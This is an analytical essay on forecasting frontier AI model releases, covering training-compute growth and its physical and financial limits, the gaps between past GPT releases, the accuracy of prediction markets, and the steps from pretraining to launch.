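The assumption about unhobbling is the weakest. Ho, Denain and colleagues' efficiency estimate of 6 times a year already reflects post-training, so adding unhobbling to it counts some gains twice. Aschenbrenner mostly avoids this because his figure of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, is closer to the estimates for pretraining alone. But unhobbling has no natural unit. Access to a calculator might raise a model's score on an arithmetic test as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would, but leave its score on a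 reading test unchanged, so the value of unhobbling in orders of magnitude depends on which tests a forecaster picks.

Combining efficiency gains with compute growth also has problems. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the two are not independent, and Nesov doubts that efficiency gains compound from year to year. For example, a better method of filtering text may help models of one size but not larger ones that need all the text they can get. The evidence on both sides is thin. Nesov points to a direct comparison in which six years of improvements to the transformer raised efficiency by a factor of about 5, or only 1.3 times a year. Critics have replied with other comparisons in which gains of about 4 times a year did compound, in one case for three years.

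The date also depends on whether growth is measured in compute alone or in effective compute, which includes gains from better methods. *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, assumes that compute and methods each add half an order of magnitude a year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would come in March 2027 for compute alone and in March 2025 for effective compute. But a hundredfold increase in effective compute is a smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later, so with better methods included, its effective compute was about 1,700 times as large. Another step of that size would take 3.2 years and end around June 2026. *Situational Awareness* has a reputation for aggressive forecasts, but its rate of compute growth is slower than Epoch AI's.

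### What limits the growth rate

Compute growth of 4 to 5 times a year is not guaranteed to continue, because most of it has come from developers buying more hardware and using it for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips, or nearly half when it considers only the five largest models at each date. Longer training runs account for about a third. That leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips, the only part that would continue without more spending.

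Spending on training has therefore had to grow quickly. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and assigned each run its share. At 2.4 times a year, a successor to GPT-4 trained with 100 times the compute would cost 12 to 18 times as much, depending on whether it took 2.9 or 3.3 years to arrive.

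A developer must also finance the whole cluster, which costs far more than one training run's share of it. Nesov puts the 2024 system at $4–5 billion and the 2026 system at $22–35 billion. The new racks of chips draw too much power for most older data centres, so buildings, cooling and power supply could bring the cost of Abilene to $40–45 billion. The biggest technology companies could afford such sums in 2024, when each was spending about $30–50 billion a year on equipment and buildings.

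Power was less of an obstacle to a hundredfold run than many people feared. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 580,000 would therefore need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta trained its largest Llama model of 2024 on 27 megawatts. But each chip in Nesov's 2026 system does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 and needs around 2,000 watts, which cuts the requirement to less than half a gigawatt.

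Chip supply was not a serious constraint on one run of this size either. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, so 580,000 is less than 3% of the total. A developer would have more difficulty getting that many into one place, or into several places with fast enough connections, and sparing them from serving customers.

Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI (2026), so companies had to commit by around 2024 to most of the capacity they used in 2026. Forecasters can therefore use permits and building sites to estimate how much computing power will be available two years ahead.

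Run length has an economic limit. Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date and has to fix its chips and methods on the day training starts. An earlier start gives more training time but means older chips and methods. If the available chips and methods improve at a continuous rate r, a run of d years delivers effective compute in proportion to

d × e^(−rd),

which is largest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about nine months, which in this simple model corresponds to chips and methods that together improve about 3.8-fold a year. On the recent trend, the largest runs would reach nine months in 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If everything else continued and run length stopped growing, fivefold growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

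### A 2024 forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that these limits would allow a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. It assumed that runs would last between two and nine months and calculated a separate ceiling for each constraint.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
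| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the training process | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Even the lowest figure is well above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so none of these constraints ruled out a hundredfold successor.

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on larger training runs. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as the one for Meta's largest Llama model. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that switching to 8-bit precision would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Under those assumptions, the run would need about 200 times as much power, or around 6 gigawatts. A company might manage with a 5-gigawatt campus, but it would have to train for more than 300 days, which is longer than the nine-month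 limit.

Chips are the next limit because the factories that package them and make their memory can expand only so fast. Epoch AI's ceiling for data is higher than text alone would allow because it included images, video and audio and assumed developers could use the same material more than once. Delays in training arise because each step requires many operations in sequence. Processing more text in each step reduces the number of steps, but beyond a certain point the extra text teaches the model less.

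The estimate for delays may have been too generous. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* put the hard limit at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It also found that moving data between and within chips would start to reduce efficiency above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the compute forecast for the 2030 run, although developers might avoid this by processing much more text in each training step.

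The 2030 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of what is feasible if companies are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. It is little more than an extension of the existing trend. At fourfold annual growth, training compute reaches 100 times GPT-4's level in July 2026 and 10,000 times in late 2029. The study added the finding that no physical limit it examined was likely to break the trend before then.

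### Growth in late 2026 and the case for a slowdown

The trend had not visibly broken by November 2026. Epoch AI still estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If a developer used all of it at 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute in about 40 days. The record for a single site had been doubling every seven months, and this data centre was slightly above that trend.

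The supply of chips was growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute can outgrow the chip supply only while the leading developers take a rising share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they had room to expand. But if their use grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% in about two years. Actual growth may be slower, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and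 OpenAI's about threefold. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that once these companies hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry can build. Developers also need the same chips to serve customers, whose demand for model-generated text seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Financing is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at that pace. But a study of Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

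In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that scaling would soon slow down. Investors facing uncertain returns would prefer to expand in stages and see how each new model sold. Larger projects would also take longer to complete, so each stage would last longer. Data on individual sites gives this some support. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to become much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to trend around the end of that year, when two sites, each equivalent to more than 3 million H100s, were due. A pause of about a year in the growth of the largest data centres would delay the largest training runs, but it would not show that growth had ended, and developers could link sites in the meantime.

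Nesov expects a sharper slowdown in 2027–2029. He estimates that the cost of a leading training system has been rising about sixfold every two years. At that rate, a system would cost roughly $150 billion in 2028, which he considers only borderline plausible, and $900 billion in 2030. If spending on each system stopped growing, compute would grow only about 2.2 times every two years, as chips and data centres became cheaper for the same performance.

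These constraints mattered little for the first hundredfold increase after GPT-4, because companies had already paid for most of the necessary hardware by 2026, but they matter far more for the next hundredfold increase. If a developer completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, fivefold annual growth would allow a run a hundred times larger in mid-2029. If compute grew only as fast as recent chip supply, at 2.5 times a year, the larger run would come in mid-2031. If spending stayed flat and prices improved at Nesov's rate, it would come in early 2038.

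## Estimating a release date from past gaps and prediction markets

Forecasters can estimate the release date of a product called GPT-5 without considering compute, using either the gaps between OpenAI's earlier models or other forecasters' predictions. In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, these two methods gave very different estimates.

The first three gaps between whole-number GPT models lasted 8.2, 15.4 and 33.6 months, roughly doubling each time. If the gap doubled again, GPT-5 would arrive 67 months after GPT-4, in October 2028. The latest gap was 2.2 times the previous one, and repeating that ratio gives April 2029. If the next gap only matched the last, GPT-5 would arrive on 28 December 2025.

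Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, expected GPT-5 in September 2024. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 62% chance of a release before 2025. Both groups expected OpenAI to reverse the trend toward longer gaps between models and produce GPT-5 more than a year faster than it had produced GPT-4.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after 28.8 months.

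| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | September 2024 | 11 months early |
| Same gap as last time | 28 December 2025 | nearly 5 months late |
| Gap doubles again | October 2028 | 3 years 2 months late |

Manifold's forecast was a probability, so it needs a different score. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 62% forecast for something that did not happen scores 0.38, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

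The Metaculus forecast looks less bad when its uncertainty is included. *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), a version of the Metaculus question that closed at the end of 2023, had a median date of 25 August 2024. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates after 10 February 2025, including 6.3% for dates after 15 May 2026. That leaves about 19% for the fifteen months in between, when the release happened. The crowd's baseline score was still −3.1, slightly worse than the zero Metaculus gives a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over all the permitted dates.

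One release date is enough to refute any forecast that used the doubling rule to exclude a release before 2028, but it is much weaker evidence for the constant-gap rule, which came closest. If someone using the constant-gap rule had given a 50% chance to the same fifteen months, the result would favour that forecast over the Metaculus one by about 2.7 to 1, enough to raise an undecided person's confidence in it from 50% to 73%. In practice the rule gave no probabilities, so there is no way to tell how much a five-month error should have surprised its users.

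### Why three gaps fit almost any curve

Three gaps are too few for us to tell which pattern of growth they follow. An exponential curve fits them well, but a quadratic curve fits them perfectly, as it would any three numbers. Simpler rules are also plausible.

| Rule | Next gap (months) | GPT-5 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three gaps | 19 | October 2024 |
| Same as the last gap | 34 | December 2025 |
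| Best-fitting straight line | 44 | November 2026 |
| Quadratic curve through all three | 62 | May 2028 |
| Last gap doubled | 67 | October 2028 |
| Last ratio repeated | 73 | April 2029 |

The dates cover four and a half years. The average gap gives nearly the same release date as the markets, so a trader who expected GPT-5 in the autumn of 2024 could also have cited the past gaps as support.

A forecaster might try to choose a rule by checking how well it would have predicted past release dates. The next table shows the results for the two simplest rules.

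| Model | Actual gap (months) | Error if the last gap is repeated | Error if the last gap is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15.4 | 7 months early | 1 month late |
| GPT-4 | 33.6 | 18 months early | 3 months early |
| GPT-5 | 28.8 | 5 months late | 38 months late |
| GPT-6 | 12.9 | 16 months late | 45 months late |

In 2023 this test would have favoured doubling the last gap, which had come within three months both times. Doubling then failed badly on the next two models. Repeating the last gap did well only for GPT-5.

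The pattern also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model for nine months. With the full release date, the three gaps are about 17, 7 and 34 months, so there is no steady doubling to extrapolate.

### What changed after 2023

All three gaps began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The company had released its early models mainly as research and faced little commercial pressure to finish the next one by a particular date. After ChatGPT, it had many paying customers, and Google and other rich companies were trying to overtake it. The earlier gaps were therefore too different from the current one to be a good guide to its length.

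Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release models sooner. It later moved GPT-5.2 forward from a planned late December 2025 release because of competitive pressure, according to the background notes for Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?* Revenue and new investment also let the company pay for larger training runs. If the gaps had grown because each model needed far more compute than the last, faster growth in spending could shorten them again.

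The effect of intermediate releases is harder to predict. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, its first reasoning models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. Such releases can lengthen the gap between whole numbers because OpenAI can satisfy customers without using the next number. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and previewed the GPT-5.6 family in June without calling either GPT-6. But frequent releases also mean that OpenAI usually has a model nearly ready that could take the next number, so it can keep the gap short if it wants.

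### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts for GPT-5 shifted considerably between 2023 and 2025, mostly in response to news from OpenAI. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a column about forecasting, describes a drop in the forecast on Manifold after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* closed, its forecasters gave a 2% chance of a release in 2023, which was correct but easy to predict so late in the year.

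Optimism about a 2024 release lasted longer. According to Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt to train GPT-5?*, the chance fell from 68% to 50% in one day in May 2024, when OpenAI announced that it had only recently begun training its next frontier model. Many traders had assumed that training began in 2023. By late November, traders on Manifold's *OpenAI* page gave a release before 2025 a 7% chance.

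In the winter of 2024–25, the median on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) was 5 July 2025, and forecasters put a 50% chance on the period from 1 May to 30 September. The median was about a month early, which is good for a forecast made roughly half a year ahead. The last median was 14 August, a week after the release, but by then forecasters had plenty of recent news to go on.

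Forecasts for GPT-4 show a similar difference between long and short range. According to *GPT-4 Predictions*, Metaculus forecasters in early 2023 gave a 50% chance of a release by May and about 93% by the end of the year. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so the forecast was slightly too late, but it was made only a few months ahead. Barnett's question *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (2021) closed in September 2021 with a median of 21 August 2022, almost seven months too early.

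The last forecasts before GPT-4 were more accurate. The final median on Metaculus' *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (2022) was 18 March 2023, four days after the actual announcement. But on 9 March the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany had said publicly that the release was imminent. *Chat GPT-4 is already here!!*, a post by a Manifold employee, describes how that remark moved the market. The employee had also met people who claimed to be trading on inside information. One of them reportedly lost heavily because OpenAI delayed the planned launch, so even a genuine tip about the schedule did not guarantee a profit.

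Forecasters predicted too late a date for GPT-6, after predicting too early a date for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In October 2025, the median on exmateriae's Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (2025) was 9 March 2027, about six months after the release. The quartiles displayed beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) implied a 50% chance of release between 26 September 2026 and 15 December 2027, a period that began three weeks after the model came out.

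| Model | Metaculus forecast made | Median date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | by September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | 7 months early |
| GPT-4 | early 2023 | around May 2023 | about 2 months late |
| GPT-5 | end of 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 11 months early |
| GPT-5 | winter 2024–25 | 5 July 2025 | 1 month early |
| GPT-6 | October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 6 months late |

The three forecasts that looked about eight months or more ahead missed by six to eleven months. They erred in both directions, so adding a delay to each would not have corrected them. The GPT-6 forecast also came from only 16 people, compared with more than 1,200 on the main GPT-5 question.

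The lack of real money at stake is unlikely to explain the forecasting errors of 2023. Metaculus forecasters had no money at stake and Manifold traders used play money, but the odds were roughly the same on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet real money, which opened a GPT-5 market in December 2023.

### Betting on a name

OpenAI decides which model is called "GPT-5", so whoever writes a prediction market question about its release has to decide how the market resolves if the expected model comes out under another name, or if a lesser model is called GPT-5.

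Forecasting sites set different rules for whether a model with another name would count as GPT-5. The RAND Forecasting Initiative would have accepted one if it was the successor to GPT-4, but not if it was an update such as GPT-4.5. Polymarket, another real-money site, used a similar rule. As reproduced in Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?*, it required the product to be named GPT-5 or be recognised as GPT-4's successor. Altman had said he was not sure OpenAI would call its next flagship GPT-5, so Manifold's *In what month will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* required OpenAI to make clear that any model with a different name was the one everyone had been expecting.

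Under these rules, resolving a question depends on judgement rather than on the model's name. “Successor” and “update” have no technical definitions, and the company that names a model also writes most of the descriptions of it. A question can fail even when no model is renamed, as Barnett's did when Metaculus resolved it as “Ambiguous”.

How accurate a forecast appears can depend on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, released in late February 2025, was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had given it that name, the Metaculus median from the end of 2023 would have been six months early instead of eleven, and the constant-gap forecast would have been ten months late instead of five. The markets would then have been more accurate than the constant-gap rule, instead of less.

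In September 2026, two Kalshi markets together gave a rough estimate of whether OpenAI would call its Astra model GPT-6. One was on whether OpenAI would release a model called GPT-6 or higher, and the other was on whether it would release Astra under any name. A contract in either market paid $1 if the event happened, so its price in cents was roughly the probability in per cent. On the afternoon of 2 September, Hari found that contracts on a release before October cost about 88 cents in the GPT-6 market and 98.5 cents in the Astra market. Dividing the first price by the second gives an 89% chance that Astra would be called GPT-6.

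That morning the GPT-6 price had fallen as low as 17 cents while the Astra price stayed above 90. Around 12:30 the GPT-6 price jumped to more than 80. Hari found no statement from OpenAI that could explain the jump, and according to the latest reporting on the name, from July, the company had not decided. He also asked six AI models to estimate the chance that Astra would be called GPT-6 if released, without showing them the prices. Their median estimate was 39%.

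OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. The afternoon's traders were right and the panel's median was on the wrong side of 50%, but this does not show that the traders had better evidence. Some may have had a tip, or they may have guessed well. Either way, a supposed forecast of technical progress had moved by more than 60 percentage points in a few hours, while expectations of the model's release hardly changed.

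Kalshi's Astra market avoided the naming problem because it also paid out if OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed that a release used the same underlying model. This works only after a company has disclosed a particular model, so nobody could have written such a question about GPT-5 in 2023. OpenAI disclosed Astra on 1 August, a month before releasing it.

### Compute and benchmark thresholds

A forecast about training compute doesn't depend on what a model is called. Metaculus has asked when someone will release a model trained with various multiples of GPT-4's compute. In October 2025, the median forecast on exmateriae's question was 31 May 2029 for 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, only a few months earlier than Epoch AI's estimate of fourfold annual growth in compute would imply.

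The main weakness is that such a bet usually has to be settled with outside estimates. If compute grows fivefold a year, a ninefold range of estimates like the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet corresponds to 16 months of growth, so two reasonable judges could disagree by more than a year about when a threshold was crossed. The bet also doesn't test the model's quality.

Few people answered these questions, and some of their forecasts are hard to reconcile. For models that the public can download, the median dates from 11 forecasters were December 2031 for 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and April 2032 for a million times. That implies a hundredfold increase in four months, which probably nobody believes.

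Benchmark thresholds are easier to check, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a bet on whether OpenAI's next GPT model will start with a score of at least 1460 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score comes from outside OpenAI, but it reflects voters' tastes as well as a model's ability, and a developer can tune a model to please voters. The bet also still depends on the model's name, because it applies only to the next "GPT" model.

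There is also no obvious score at which a model becomes a generation better than GPT-4. A question writer must choose the threshold before anyone knows how fast scores will rise. If it is too low, an ordinary update will pass it. If the test is too narrow, a model could pass through special training without improving much elsewhere. Metaculus forecasters gave a 14% chance that an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, before 2026. That question was clear and did not depend on OpenAI's choice of name, but a model could reach the score without being much better at writing or office work.

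Manifold defined a "GPT-5-level model" as any model OpenAI officially placed in the GPT-5 family or a later generation. In one copy of the page, traders gave a 97% chance of a new such model before July 2026. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes "GPT-5-level" depend on a product name, even though the phrase sounds like a level of capability.

Combining several thresholds would work better than using any one. A question could ask when any company's model, whatever its name, will pass a fixed set of varied tests by a margin based on the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Whoever writes the question would still have to decide how much each test should count.

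### The next whole number

The gap from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 392 days, about 13 months, the shortest since the one between GPT-1 and GPT-2. It would be 14 months if release is defined as the start of the global ChatGPT rollout, which according to OpenAI was 7 October 2026. By then the company had also announced GPT-6.1 Sol.

If OpenAI's next gap between models were 392 days, the same as the latest one, GPT-7 would arrive on 30 September 2027. A gap of nearly 20 months, the average of all five so far, would put it in late April 2028. Doubling the latest gap would put it in late October 2028.

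Polymarket's *GPT-7 released by...?* opened the day after Astra's release. An early copy shows a 26% chance of a release by 30 June 2027 and 76% by the end of that year. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it passes 50% in late September, which is almost exactly when GPT-7 would arrive if the last gap repeated. The traders may have used that rule themselves, so the agreement is not independent support for the date. They had also bet only $4,679 in total, whereas bets on one earlier OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information.

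The rules of this market are stricter about names than the GPT-5 rules were. Any general-purpose OpenAI model counts if its name includes "GPT" and a version number of 7 or higher, even if it belongs to Luna, the smallest size, but a far more capable model called GPT-6.9 would not count. The market therefore forecasts when OpenAI will next use a whole version number, regardless of the model's capability.

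## Estimating a release date from training runs, company statements and launch decisions

Besides using the gaps between past releases and prediction-market prices, a forecaster can estimate a launch date by tracking the work that leads to it. A developer gets a cluster of chips ready, pretrains a base model on it, post-trains and tests the model, sets aside enough chips to serve customers, and launches. A forecaster who learns when a training run started can add the time the remaining steps usually take.

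OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. The training run had taken only 90 to 100 days. Between training and release, OpenAI evaluated the model, improved it and looked for ways to make it misbehave. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), this work included six months of repeated alignment, with reinforcement learning that also rewarded safe answers.

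Outsiders have to rely on estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The model came out on 27 February 2025, about five months after the likely end of training.

| Step | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | about two years |
| Pretraining | 90–100 days for GPT-4, 90–165 days for GPT-4.5 |
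| Post-training and safety testing | 195–225 days for GPT-4, about 150 for GPT-4.5, at least 30 for GPT-5.5 |
| Adding safeguards after a worrying test result | 27 days for GPT-6 Astra |
| Finding enough chips to serve users | no public figure |
| Widening access after the first launch | 34 days for GPT-6 Astra, 6 days for GPT-6.2 |

Companies do some of this work in parallel, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the rows. From the start of pretraining to launch, GPT-4 took roughly nine and a half to eleven months and GPT-4.5 took nine to ten.

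Those durations show a mistake in the earliest forecasts. To launch GPT-5 in November 2023, OpenAI would have had to start training it between December 2022 and February 2023, before GPT-4 was released. If Epoch AI's dates are right, about 14 of the 23 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 passed before OpenAI started training GPT-4.5. It may have been waiting for hardware, since Nesov dates training systems with 100,000 H100s to 2024.

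### What outsiders can see

Satellite images are most useful early on, when a company is building its cluster. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4.5 partly on images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, but its high estimate of the number of chips is two and a half times its low one. Because the length of the run is also uncertain, the total could be between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days. At fivefold annual growth, it would take about eleven months to go from the low end of that range to the high end, although the estimates of chip count and run length are unlikely to both be wrong in the same direction by the full amount.

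Images also can't show what the chips are doing. Using figures that OpenAI showed to investors, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. That leaves at least three-quarters of the research and training budget for experiments and other models, so a busy cluster is weak evidence that the next flagship is in training.

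Power permits appear even earlier, but they concern the site rather than the model. Job advertisements are even weaker evidence, because a large AI company is always hiring people to train and test models.

OpenAI applied to register "GPT-5" as a trademark in the United States on 18 July 2023, which encouraged people who thought a launch was near. But an American applicant can file for a name it only intends to use. About ten months passed before OpenAI announced that it was training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 more than two years after the filing.

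Leaks range from accurate to worthless. In a post reproduced by Digital Trends, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote on 27 March 2023 that GPT-5 was due to finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to reach human-level general intelligence. Less than three weeks later, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.

### OpenAI's signals about GPT-5

OpenAI's own statements were a better guide than the rumours, but few of them contained a date.

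| Date | Signal | What it suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Altman says OpenAI is not training GPT-5 and won't for some time | no launch in 2023 | correct |
| July 2023 | OpenAI applies for the GPT-5 trademark | the company wants to keep the name | it used the name two years later |
| November 2023 | Altman says work on GPT-5 is under way | no particular date | the next large training run probably began six months later |
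| May 2024 | OpenAI says it has recently begun training its next frontier model | a launch in spring 2025 | GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August |
| June 2024 | Murati expects the next generation in a year and a half | December 2025 | more than four months too late |
| October 2024 | Altman rules out a model called GPT-5 that year | 2025 at the earliest | correct |
| February 2025 | Altman's roadmap promises GPT-4.5 in weeks and GPT-5 in months | mid-2025 | GPT-4.5 in 15 days, GPT-5 in nearly six months |
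| April 2025 | Altman puts two reasoning models first and GPT-5 "in a few months" | summer 2025 | four months |
| June 2025 | Altman expects GPT-5 probably that summer | by September | 7 August |

In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time." If OpenAI had started the next day and taken as long as it did with GPT-4, GPT-5 would have come out between late January and early March 2024. That alone ruled out a November 2023 release, and "for some time" implied an even later date.

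The notice of May 2024 allows a more exact test. Digital Trends quotes OpenAI as hoping the new model would bring "next-level capabilities", and its article on GPT-5 treats the notice as news about GPT-5. A forecaster who assumed that training began on the day of the notice, 28 May, and applied GPT-4's durations would have expected the run to end around the start of September 2024 and the launch to come between 9 March and 18 April 2025. GPT-4.5 was released ten days before that window, and GPT-5 almost four months after it.

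So the method worked very well for the model OpenAI was training, which Epoch AI's dates suggest was GPT-4.5. The mistake was assuming that OpenAI would call this model GPT-5.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, forecast in an interview with Dartmouth's engineering school that the next generation would arrive in about December 2025. She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school pupil, and said the next generation would reach the level of a PhD. Her date was too late, but it was closer than the rumours at the time, which pointed to late 2024, and much closer than any market forecast from 2023. It also happened to match the date obtained by assuming that the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would repeat.

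By February 2025 the training run was no longer the main guide to GPT-5's release date. Altman's roadmap that month described GPT-5 as a system that would combine several of OpenAI's technologies, including its reasoning model o3, which the company would no longer release separately. In April he said OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini after all, and GPT-5 would take a few months longer, because combining everything was harder than expected and the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. A forecast that estimates a release date from training compute doesn't account for either reason.

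Altman's denials were more reliable than his promises. He was right both times he said that something would not happen soon. He can safely rule out a near-term launch because OpenAI decides when to start a training run and what to call the resulting model. When he promises a launch, he depends on work that his staff have not finished. He also wants to keep customers and worry competitors, which gives him a reason to make vague promises such as "months".

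### GPT-5.5, from the end of pretraining to launch

Outsiders had an unusually clear signal before OpenAI released its next big base model. On 24 March 2026, The Information reported that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Altman had told employees to expect a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Brockman confirmed that it was Spud.

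GPT-5.5 launched 30 days after the report, so Altman's "few weeks" was accurate. The lag was about a seventh of GPT-4's. A forecaster who heard the news in March and assumed that GPT-5.5 would take as long as GPT-4 would have expected it between early October and early November, more than five months too late.

The lag between the end of pretraining and release was at least 30 days, because pretraining could have ended before the news got out. On 11 March, Altman said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would become the best model in the world at its Abilene site. SemiAnalysis later claimed that the work there was reinforcement learning. If both were talking about Spud, pretraining was over by 11 March and the lag was at least 43 days. Even 43 days is less than a quarter of GPT-4's lag.

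Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had prepared much of the testing and protection in advance. In OpenAI's *Prezantojmë GPT‑5.5* (2026), the Albanian edition of the launch announcement, the company says it had worked for months with outside experts on its cybersecurity safeguards. It had introduced the first of them with GPT-5.2 in December and improved them with each later model. It had also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the launch.

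By 2026 OpenAI was also used to launching models often. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reports that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic was winning business customers with its programming tool, Claude Code.

OpenAI also had to prepare to serve the model. The Decoder reported that the company decided to shut down Sora, its video app, partly to free chips for Spud. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 to run on the same kinds of Nvidia systems it had used for training. It rewrote the software that divides requests among the chips, which raised the speed of text generation by more than 20%. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 answers as fast as GPT-5.4, even though more capable models are often slower.

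Although the final stage was short, Brockman described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Outsiders who relied on the end of pretraining as a signal had about a month's warning of a model that had been in preparation since 2024.

### Why a finished model may wait

A company may not want to release a model as soon as it finishes training. It may lack the chips to serve millions of people, as Altman feared with GPT-5, or consider the model too weak for its expected name, as probably happened with GPT-4.5. Different products may also need different safeguards. OpenAI held GPT-5.5 back from outside developers for a day after it reached ChatGPT because API access required other safeguards.

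Government reviews may also delay a release. In August 2026 the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, but companies did not yet know how long a review would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The clearest delays of 2026 were for safety reasons. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities, a model that has them needs matching safeguards before release. At the highest level, "Critical", it also needs them during development. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. More training can therefore make a model more useful but also add to the work the company must do before launch.

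### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

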